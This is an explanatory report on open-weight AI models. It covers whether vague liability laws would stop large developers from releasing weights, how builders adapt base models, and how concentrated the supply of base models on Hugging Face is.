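# How far open AI depends on large developers' model weights, and whether legal uncertainty would stop their release

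## What open-weight release is, and the argument that law could end it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and whoever has them can run the model on their own computers, study it and change it. Companies including Meta, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek have released such models, and startups, universities and public bodies that could not afford to train a large model build on them. Legislators have proposed legal duties for the developers of powerful models. Critics argue that such duties would lead large developers to stop releasing weights. This argument became prominent in 2024 during the dispute over SB 1047, a California bill.

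Open-weight release became a central issue in American politics again in July 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model on July 16 and published the weights on July 27. According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), independent measures place the model within one generation of the leading American models. That same month, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter defending open weights. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes the letter as the latest turn in a long debate over how safety rules should treat open development.

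### Weights, base models and derivatives

A model's weights are numbers. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) lists the first ten of the about 70 billion weights in Meta's Llama 3 70B, and they are small decimals such as 0.0005 and -0.0016. A program of fewer than 300 lines multiplies the weights with other numbers that represent the user's text to predict the next word. Training begins with random weights. The computer passes some text through the model, compares the prediction with the word that came next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction better. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.

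A base model is one that a developer trains from scratch at large scale and that others then adapt. The most common way to adapt it is fine-tuning, which continues training from the existing weights on a much smaller dataset. Any model made from another model's weights, by fine-tuning or otherwise, is a derivative.

Training the base model takes far more computation than fine-tuning it, generally more than 99% of the total according to Howard. One of his examples is Dolphin, a derivative of Alibaba's Qwen 2 72B, whose makers fine-tuned it for roughly 0.03% of the time that Qwen 2 took to train. Qwen 2's answers described Taiwan as an inseparable part of China and dismissed reports of detention camps in Xinjiang as lies. Dolphin's answers described Taiwan's status as disputed and gave an account of the camps. A small team can therefore get a great deal from someone else's base model, which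 is the main reason to want open weights. With little further training, the team can also undo behaviour that the original developer put there on purpose, which is the main reason to worry about open weights.

### From closed models to open source

Developers have several options between secrecy and full publication. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) arranges them by how much access outsiders get. The table follows that scale, and its last example comes from *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), a Stanford policy brief.

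| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through a particular application | Midjourney v7 |
| API access | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, on the developer's terms | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | Download the model and run it anywhere | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
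| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Also inspect and reuse the training materials, within a licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | The same, without restrictions on use | GPT-NeoX (EleutherAI) |

An application programming interface (API) lets one program send requests to another. A customer who fine-tunes a model through an API never receives the weights, so the developer keeps control of both the original and the adapted version.

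"Open source" has a narrower meaning than "downloadable", though people often use it for every downloadable model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, also has one for AI. It requires the weights, the code, and either the training data or sufficiently detailed information about the data to be available under open-source licences, according to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025). Meta's Llama models don't meet this definition because their licences carry restrictions, including one in Llama 2 against companies with more than 700 million monthly users, and Meta has not published the training code. Models with disclosed training data fell from over 79% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). The legal argument is mainly about weights, because builders who have them don't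 need to pay to train the base model again.

### Why publishing weights differs from selling access

A company that sells access to a model runs the model itself, so it can log requests, close the account of a customer who is planning a crime, and fix a fault for every user at once. It loses these powers when it publishes the weights. It cannot see what people do with the model on their own machines, and it can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real barrier to casual misusers, but anyone who already has a copy can keep it or post it elsewhere.

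Safeguards are weaker too. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a cyberattack, but a person with the weights can fine-tune the refusals away. None of this is seriously disputed. Even Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the July letter, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

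The size of the difference in practice is less settled. Bommasani and colleagues point out that determined attackers also defeat the safeguards on closed models. Some protections also survive publication better than others. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful material from the training data resisted malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though such filtering may also remove some of the model's useful abilities. OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models before publishing them in 2025 by fine-tuning them for harmful purposes, and reported that the results stayed below its thresholds for high capability. These methods reduce what a thief or terrorist could get out of the weights, but they do not restore the developer's ability to intervene after release.

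Developers therefore have to take precautions before publication, and they have allowed very different amounts of time for this. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) compares five releases. OpenAI waited 264 days after announcing GPT-2 to publish its largest version, and Moonshot waited 11 days with Kimi K3. The weights for Llama 3.1, DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss came out on the day the models were announced.

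Because release is permanent, the models already in circulation would remain available even if every large developer stopped publishing tomorrow, a point that critics of safety laws seldom dwell on. Those who build on these models would lose future improvements, and their base models would fall further behind each year.

### Civil liability and the chilling effect

Civil liability is a legal responsibility that a court enforces by ordering payment or another remedy rather than criminal punishment. Its most common basis is negligence, or undue carelessness. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, the injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and caused an injury by doing so. To show causation, they must establish that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the two are connected closely enough for the law to recognise. The standard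 of proof is a likelihood above 50%. "Reasonable care", a phrase central to many AI proposals, means the precautions a reasonable person would have taken in the circumstances, and a court decides what those were after the harm has occurred. Legislators can also write such a duty into a statute and let a public official sue for penalties.

Giving a product away does not by itself remove the maker's duty of care. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) traces the assumption that it does to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that once shielded charities from lawsuits. Choi argues that the public benefit of open models is no reason to excuse their makers from due care.

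A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful and useful activity because they fear legal consequences. The idea comes from American free-speech law, and Frederick Schauer gave the first comprehensive account of it in 1978, according to *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022). In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about criminal threats, the U.S. Supreme Court named three fears behind the effect: that speakers will misjudge their own words, that the legal system will misjudge those words, and that even a successful defence will be expensive. All three apply easily to a company deciding whether to publish a model. But Penney considers the conventional theory narrow and empirically weak, because people also change their behaviour to fit what they think others expect. A developer might likewise hold back weights under pressure from its peers or the public, and an observer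 could mistake that for fear of a lawsuit.

### The argument in five claims

Put together, the critics' case runs as follows.

1. The open ecosystem needs strong base models.
2. A few large developers supply them.
3. Vague legal duties raise the expected cost of publishing weights.
4. Those developers would therefore withhold their weights.
5. Nobody would replace them.

*A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, an Understanding AI newsletter article about SB 1047, makes most of this argument. It says that startups use open weights because they cannot afford to train their own models, and that a company's lawyers will advise caution if a law could be read as imposing millions of dollars in liability. AI as Normal Technology's *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?* goes further and calls liability for downstream harms a de facto ban on open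 models. Each step in the argument is a factual claim that evidence could disprove.

The ecosystem depends on strong base models only if derivatives improve markedly when their makers switch to a stronger base, and by more than better fine-tuning of the old one could achieve. Builders must also lack a good alternative, such as renting a closed model or training a small one. If teams could get nearly the same results from two-year-old weights, a halt in publication would do them little harm for some time.

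If supply is concentrated, most derivatives of the models in use should trace back to the same few companies year after year. The argument also requires those companies to be within the law's reach, and an American duty of care affects Meta more directly than it affects a laboratory in China. That condition has become harder to meet. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models of September 2026 were Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8.

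The claim about cost holds only if a vague duty raises a developer's expected cost of liability more for publishing weights than for selling access. Otherwise, the duty gives the developer no reason to prefer one over the other. That cost is roughly the chance that a court finds against the developer multiplied by the sum at stake, plus the cost of compliance and legal defence. Bommasani and colleagues expect it to rise more for publication, because a developer that cannot control later use is more exposed to liability for it. Slater observes that many bills are written as if a single company governs everything downstream. Direct evidence would include legal advice, insurance prices, warnings to investors, and a difference between places with vague rules and places with precise ones.

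Withholding is the easiest link in the argument to observe but also the easiest to misread, because companies have other reasons to keep weights private. A simple fall in releases would therefore be much weaker evidence of a new law's effect than a developer withholding the weights of models the law covers while still publishing those of other models and selling access to both kinds. OpenAI published no open-weight language model between GPT-2 in 2019 and gpt-oss in August 2025, a gap that began five years before SB 1047. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* attributes the leading laboratories' reluctance to publish even older models partly to fear of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

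The critics are right about replacement if, after a large developer withdraws, no other company, university or government publishes a comparable base model soon enough to matter. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 is evidence against them, because it made available a capable reasoning model that no American laboratory could withhold. A substitute may still be worse than the model it replaces. The Manhattan Institute cites tests in which Chinese models were far easier than American ones to manipulate into ignoring their safeguards.

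The full conclusion needs all five claims, so it is less likely to be true than any one of them. If, for illustration, each claim had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A milder conclusion can hold even if one of the claims is false. If replacements arrive late or are of lower quality, the law has still harmed everyone downstream.

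### The case for deterring some releases

Many supporters of legal duties accept that liability would stop some releases and see this as the purpose of the law. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz told Understanding AI that if SB 1047 stopped a company from publishing a model, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped."

The argument for this view is economic as well as moral. A developer gains reputation or sales of related products by publishing a model, but other people bear most of the harm if someone uses it in an attack. Without liability, the developer therefore has reason to publish some models whose expected harm exceeds their benefit. A developer can also publish a withheld model later but cannot take back a published one, so even a modest chance of very large harm can justify waiting. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk, each acceptable by itself, can add up to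 a substantial increase over successive releases.

Recent evidence has strengthened this case. In 2023 Bommasani and colleagues found little proof that open models added to the risk already posed by closed models and search engines, and they thought the evidence on biological weapons was weak. Bengio and colleagues report that by 2025 several companies were adding safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. According to Hedlin, the British government's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the best open models trailed the best closed models in cyber capabilities by only four to seven months. An ability that closed developers monitor may therefore be available without any monitoring within a year.

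Supporters of open weights reply that the same models help people find and repair weaknesses. Microsoft and the other signatories argue that defenders need capabilities comparable to those of attackers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which did not sign, agrees with much of the letter but doubts that this argument holds in biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years. Howard argues that stored weights harm nobody by themselves, and would place legal duties on those who deploy a model in a working system. Such duties would reach careless businesses but would do much less to stop someone who intends an attack and does not plan to obey the law.

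Both sides can accept the Carnegie Endowment's (2024) view that the vast majority of releases up to then had caused no known harm greater than their apparent benefits, and that some future models could warrant more restriction. A fall in the number of releases would then be a chilling effect to the extent that the missing models would have been lawful and useful to publish, and successful deterrence to the extent that they would have been too dangerous. A vague duty is likely to produce some of each, because developers cannot tell in advance how a court will judge their models. Amodei proposes mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Testing would give developers better information about the danger, but someone would still have to decide how much danger is acceptable.

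## How smaller and specialised models are made from base weights

The critics' first claim, that the open ecosystem needs strong base models, depends on what builders take from those models. Of the eight common ways to make a new model from an old one, seven require the old model's weights. The eighth, distillation, requires only the old model's outputs, so builders can also use it on a closed model.

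| Method | What the builder does | What the builder needs |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Trains every weight further on a small dataset | The weights |
| Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) | Freezes the weights and trains a small addition to them | The weights, both to train the addition and to use it |
| Continued pretraining | Trains the model on a large body of new text | The weights |
| Reinforcement learning | Makes the model's successful answers more likely | The weights and a way to score answers |
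| Pruning | Removes parts of the model and retrains the rest | The weights |
| Quantization | Stores each weight less precisely | The weights |
| Merging | Combines the weights of related models | The weights of each model |
| Distillation | Trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher | The teacher's outputs, and usually another model's weights for the student |

A closed developer can offer some of these methods as a service, as OpenAI does with fine-tuning, but the customer loses the adapted model if the developer withdraws the service.

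### Training the base model further

Full fine-tuning trains a base model on new examples, such as questions with good answers or customer-service conversations, and can change all of its weights. The result is a complete model as large as the original. This takes a lot of memory because the computer must store several extra numbers for each weight to work out how to change it. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that fully fine-tuning GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, took 1.2 terabytes of memory.

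LoRA, the method they proposed, leaves the base model as it is. Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For each matrix W0 that the builder wants to adapt, LoRA adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

W = W0 + BA

If W0 has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is small, and training changes only A and B. B starts as all zeros, so at first the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model. A 4096 by 4096 matrix contains 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A and B contain 65,536 numbers each, so the builder trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% of the original count.

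Hu and colleagues hypothesised that a model needs only a simple change to its weights to learn a new task, and their results supported this. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, DeBERTa XXL scored an average of 91.3 when they used their method, LoRA, to train 4.7 million added weights, and 91.1 when they fine-tuned all 1.5 billion of its original weights. With GPT-3, LoRA reduced the memory needed for training to 350 gigabytes, and the adaptation fitted in a 35-megabyte file. Running the adapted version requires both that file and the 350-gigabyte base model.

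Continued pretraining trains a base model further on its original task, predicting the next word, with text from a new field or language. It takes far more data than fine-tuning and suits cases where the base model lacks knowledge. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested copies of the open model OLMo 2 7B that its developers had saved during training. After 3,896 billion tokens of mostly web text (a token is a word or part of one), the model solved 2.5% of a set of newly generated arithmetic problems. After 5 billion more tokens from a carefully chosen mixture, it solved 13.5%. The original developers did this extra training, but anyone with the weights and similar data could do the same.

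### What builders save

A common rule of thumb puts a language model's training compute at 6ND operations (FLOP), where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The computer performs about two operations per weight to predict each token and about four to work out how the weights should change. For a model with 30 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text, the sum is:

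6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

For a fine-tune of the same model on 100 million tokens, it is:

6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Training the base model takes 150,000 times as much computation as the fine-tune. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the fine-tune would take 12.5 hours on one chip and cost $25. The base model would take almost 1.9 million chip-hours and cost about $3.75 million, and its developer would also pay for staff, data and failed experiments.

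The ratio varies widely between projects. Dolphin, Howard's example, took roughly 0.03% of its base model's training time, a ratio of about 3,300 to 1. For models that use only some of their weights for each token, N in the rule should count only the weights used. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights but uses 42 billion at a time, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), so N would be 42 billion.

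At these costs, a startup or university department cannot replace a lost supplier by training its own base model. How much a builder would lose by keeping an old base model depends on whether further training can add what that model lacks.

### Shrinking and combining models

Muse Spark Open is too large for most builders' computers, because its 816 billion weights take up about 1.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight. Quantization rounds each weight to one of a smaller set of values, and at 4 bits per weight the model would need about 408 gigabytes. The rounding makes the model somewhat less accurate, but it requires little or no training, so volunteers can do it quickly after a release. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found that of the eighteen models people had made directly from IBM's Granite 3.1, thirteen were quantizations and five were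 fine-tunes. Quantization lets more people use an existing model but gives it no new abilities.

Pruning removes the parts of a model that seem to contribute least, then retrains what is left. In 2024 Nvidia pruned its Nemotron-4 15B, a model with 15 billion weights, to make Minitron 8B. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) reports that this took 40 times fewer training tokens than Nvidia's earlier Nemotron-3 8B. During retraining, the smaller model learned to match the probabilities the larger one gave each possible next token. A successor project, *Minitron-SSM* (2025), cut Nemotron-H from 8 billion weights to 4 billion and again used the larger model as a teacher. Nvidia had already trained the larger models itself, but an outsider could make this saving only if someone published one.

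Merging combines models by arithmetic on their weights, and the simplest method is to average the weights. Someone with one model fine-tuned for mathematics and another for Japanese may get a merged model that does some of both without further training. This normally works only when the models descend from the same base, because otherwise the corresponding weights serve different functions. Merging therefore depends on many people having adapted the same published model.

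### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Reinforcement learning has produced some of the largest gains in mathematics and programming. In the usual method, a model attempts a problem several times and a program checks each final answer. Training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. Before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025).

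If reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities, a builder with old weights and enough computing power can catch up with a newer base model. If it only makes existing abilities more reliable, the builder is limited to the abilities the old base model already has.

One reason to expect a ceiling is that the model can learn from a problem only if it already solves it sometimes. GRPO, a common algorithm for this training, scores each attempt at a problem against the average of its group. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average and the problem has no effect on the weights, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains.

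Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested the limits of what models can solve by giving them many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each try, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will almost always fail on a single try, but has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring which problems it can solve at all.

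Researchers compared Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions that had undergone reinforcement learning, using problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions solved more problems in a single try, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-weight base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 tries. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because the researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 very hard problems and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could.

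Three replies from 2026 qualify this result without overturning it. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models with the models they started from, several of which were shared. At tight limits on answer length, 82% of the change came from finishing before the limit. With looser limits, the trained models gained mostly by being right more often. Problems that the starting model had failed in all eight tries added at most 2.1 percentage points to the score. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and 3.5% of these successes held up. The starting models were all reasoning models already, so reinforcement learning may have had less left to add.

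Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, disagree with Yue about what the falling scores mean. They found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but more became unsolvable. They attribute the losses to excessive training on problems the model can already solve. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they restricted training to problems with no observed successes, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. This is good evidence that training can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but 256 failures do not prove that a problem was beyond the base model. A model with a 0.1% chance of success per try would fail all 256 about 77% of the time.

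Cai and colleagues got a much larger gain by training five models in three rounds, with a stronger teacher supplying worked solutions in each round to about 20 problems near the edge of the model's ability. Their method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Some of the starting scores look too low, though. A reasoning model distilled by DeepSeek solved no AIME 2024 problems on the first try, which suggests that the test conditions lowered its score. Part of the gain may come from Yang's "finishing" effect.

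These results come from fairly small models and short training runs. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger runs would take a model beyond what its base model can already do, and frontier developers can afford runs that no university could attempt. But most builders who depend on other people's weights have small budgets, so these experiments are close to their situation. For them, reinforcement learning is a good way to make a base model's answers more reliable, but it does not make up well for a weak base model. The added reliability is still valuable, because few users will ask a question 256 times and check every answer.

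### Why the same training works on some base models only

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found stranger evidence of how much the base model matters. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers at random in one version and rewarding only wrong answers in another. They then tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
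|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Selected wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the right format | 13.8 |

The researchers repeated the experiment on nine other models. Rewards unrelated to correctness often helped the Qwen models, but they almost never helped the Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. A team that tested its method only on Qwen could easily have credited the method with a gain that came from the base model.

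Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write out its reasoning as Python code, which it cannot run. The model answered 60.9% of problems correctly when it wrote code and 28.0% when it did not. Training with poor rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. In the 2026 revision of their paper, they attribute this increase to a feature of GRPO that strengthens common behaviours even when the rewards carry no information. Greater use of code cannot explain the whole effect, because using it in every answer would have added only about 11.5 percentage points if accuracy with and without code had stayed the same.

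Other researchers suspect that Qwen had seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review that calls the question open, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete only 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which made this comparison, also found that only correct rewards gave stable gains on problems the model could not have seen. In Shao and colleagues' own results on AIME 2025, which postdates the models' training data, the poor rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, which is consistent with that finding. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu separately object that studies of this kind report low starting scores, which make the gains look larger.

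Memorised answers cannot explain all the gains from random rewards, because Mao and colleagues also found gains on arithmetic problems they had generated themselves. They also compared saved copies of OLMo 2 that differed only in how much training they had received, which separates the base model's influence from that of its brand or size. With correct rewards, reinforcement learning added 0.4 points to a copy from early in pretraining and 79.5 points to one from the end. Random rewards added only 4.3 points to the copy from the end of pretraining. After training on a further 5 billion tokens of selected text, random rewards added 26.8 points on average, although half of the eight runs produced most of that gain and later copies sometimes got worse.

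Two of these copies had the same score of 3.5% before reinforcement learning. With the same correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. A builder therefore cannot judge a base model by its current scores alone, and a better base model can improve results more than better feedback does. This supports the critics' claim of dependence. But the study also suggests that someone left with an older model could improve it cheaply through continued pretraining. By the 6ND rule and the chip prices assumed above, continued pretraining of a 7-billion-weight model on 5 billion tokens would cost about $300, though choosing the text would be much harder than running the training.

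### Distillation and the need for a student

DeepSeek published the best-known distillation experiment with its R1 model. It assembled about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, then used them to fine-tune Qwen and Llama models with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights. It also tried large-scale reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-weight model. The distilled models did better than the small models that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). The larger distilled models also beat OpenAI's o1-mini in mathematics and programming.

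DeepSeek was judging its own work, and a longer reinforcement learning run might have narrowed the gap. Yue and colleagues, who were independent of DeepSeek, gave the 7-billion-weight distilled Qwen the same many-attempts test, and it stayed well above its base model however many attempts both had. Distillation had added abilities that the base model did not show, which reinforcement learning had not done. It is therefore the clearest exception to the idea that a base model fixes the limits of its derivatives.

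But each of these students relied on two large developers, with Alibaba or Meta supplying the weights and DeepSeek supplying the examples. A builder could in principle train a student from random weights on a teacher's outputs, but would then have to pay for base-model training and trillions of tokens of text. In practice, distillation improves an existing base model and seldom removes the need for one.

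A teacher model with published weights is also more useful than a closed one. With the weights, a builder can generate unlimited examples, see all the reasoning, and copy the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, as Nvidia did with Minitron. A customer of a closed model usually gets only the text of the answer. The provider can hide the reasoning, limit the number of requests, and close accounts that appear to be used for distillation.

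Closed developers have good reason to forbid distillation, because a rival that distils their model gets part of the benefit of their research while paying only for the answers. After R1 appeared, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used the outputs of OpenAI's models, and its terms of use forbid customers to build competing models from those outputs. These terms bind customers by contract, but they are hard to enforce against a company that is in another country or uses false accounts. A builder who downloads a dataset of answers from the internet may never have agreed to them. DeepSeek, by contrast, published R1 under a licence that allows anyone to distil it.

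It therefore matters to the critics' argument whether a developer that stops publishing weights still sells access to its models. If it does, builders could keep using those models to improve the base models they already have, as far as the developer's terms and technical barriers allow. They would depend on its permission, which it can withdraw, unlike weights it has already published. The improved models would also keep many limits of their old design. For example, Muse Spark Open takes in images and audio and can handle a million tokens at once, and a builder cannot give an old text-only model those abilities just by training it on a newer model's written answers.

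## Who supplies the base models that others build on

For language models, the evidence supports the critics' second claim, that a few large developers supply the base models. By early 2026, most new derivatives were built on Alibaba's Qwen family, and most of the rest on Meta's and Google's models. But the leading supplier has changed twice since 2023, and the current one is a Chinese company that American law can't easily reach.

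Almost all of this evidence comes from Hugging Face, the main site where developers share weights. It held more than three million public models by late November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026).

### Family trees of models

People who upload a derivative model to Hugging Face can add a tag naming the model they started from. Laufer and colleagues collected these tags for all 1.86 million models then on the site and joined them into family trees. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 contains 147 models across five generations, but only two of Granite's eighteen direct descendants have descendants of their own.

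Most fine-tunes are built directly on the original supplier's model rather than on another fine-tune. The researchers found 191,072 links between a model and its fine-tune, and in only 40,922 of them, about one in five, was the parent also a fine-tune. A few lines of descent, however, ran to nearly 40 generations.

The model with the most direct descendants was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from the German startup Black Forest Labs. However, Laufer and colleagues treated each size of a model as a separate family, so their ranking understates the role of a company like Alibaba, which publishes many sizes.

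The tags also depend on the uploader's care and honesty, and a derivative without a tag looks like an original model. Uploaders are not always careful about licences either. About 15% of derivatives had a different licence from their parent, often a more permissive one, which may breach the parent's terms.

### From Mistral to Meta to Alibaba

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) studied a narrower group of about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT. It left out image generators and small models that only search or classify text. It counted a derivative only if its tag named one of these models and it had more than five downloads, and it excluded copies that changed only the file format.

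The lead in supplying base models passed from Mistral to Meta to Qwen in little more than two years. Mistral, a French company, supplied the base for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023, and Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, by which time Meta's had fallen to 11%. Downloads changed more slowly, and Qwen passed Meta's Llama only in September 2025. By March 2026, Qwen had 942 million downloads and Llama had 476 million.

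Supply was therefore concentrated throughout, but no company led for long. Mistral and Meta lost their leads while they were still publishing models, because builders preferred a competitor's. These cases show that builders will change suppliers when a better model is available, but not how they would cope if the leader withdrew and nobody offered a model as good.

Lambert and Brand also list the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes, as of May 2026. The last column of this table names the developers whose base models those ten use.

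| Weights (billions) | Most downloaded model | Downloads (millions) | Developers of the base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Qwen3-0.6B | 108.0 | Alibaba, Google, Microsoft, EleutherAI, Hugging Face |
| 1–5 | Qwen3-VL-2B | 206.8 | Alibaba, Meta |
| 7–9 | Llama 3.1 8B | 152.4 | Alibaba, Meta, Mistral |
| 10–50 | gpt-oss-20b | 68.3 | Alibaba, Meta, OpenAI, Google, Mistral |
| 50–100 | Llama 3.1 70B | 21.6 | Meta, Alibaba |
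| 100–250 | gpt-oss-120b | 37.8 | Alibaba, Mistral, OpenAI |
| Over 250 | DeepSeek R1 | 24.8 | DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai |

Of these 70 models, 30 use Alibaba's weights, 17 use Meta's, and the remaining 23 use weights from nine other organisations. Four of the 70 are adaptations of Qwen or Llama by other developers, two by DeepSeek and two by the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Part of this concentration comes from the choice of models, because Lambert and Brand set out to track prominent developers.

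### How many models descend from Qwen

Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives and 82,506 derivatives of Google's models in its August 2026 report, which Constellation Research quotes. Qwen's count was 4.7 times Llama's, which puts Llama at about 32,000. People were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day, a rate consistent with the total of more than 170,000 that 凤凰网 reported at the start of December.

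Other totals use different definitions. In March, Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives, which may include models on other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

Many derivatives are only repackaged copies. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, reports 28,531 Qwen models converted to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. Alibaba published 54 of them. If Hugging Face included these conversions in its total, they made up almost a fifth of it.

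On the other hand, the total leaves out some models that descend from Qwen. The third-largest source of derivatives, after Alibaba and Google, is Unsloth, an account that publishes copies of other developers' models in forms that are easier to run or fine-tune. Someone who fine-tunes Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model may name that copy as the parent, although the weights came from Alibaba. The count of 151,448 therefore probably exaggerates how much new work people have done with Qwen, and may understate how many builders depend on it.

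### Chinese and American shares

Estimates of China's share vary widely with what researchers count.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of models less than a year old, by uploader, August 2024 to August 2025 (*Economies of Open Intelligence*) | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Cumulative downloads of prominent language models to March 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | 56% | 36% |
| New derivatives of those models, February 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | 70% | About 26% |

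Hugging Face's own figure, in its March report, was 41% of downloads over the previous year for Chinese models.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* gives the lowest figure largely because it assigns each model to whoever uploaded it. Unaffiliated individuals account for 33.8% of the downloads in the table's first row, and international online groups for another 23.8%. If a volunteer uploads a compressed copy of Qwen, downloads of that copy don't count towards China's share. Lambert and Brand's figures are better evidence of who supplies the original language models.

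Almost all of China's lead in derivatives comes from Alibaba, whose Qwen models accounted for 69 of the 70 percentage points. Other Chinese companies publish stronger or larger models, but few people adapt them. Moonshot's Kimi models attract a lot of attention, yet people downloaded Qwen models about 55 times as often in the first seven months of 2026, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*. Alibaba publishes models in many sizes, including some that run on a laptop, while Moonshot focuses on very large ones.

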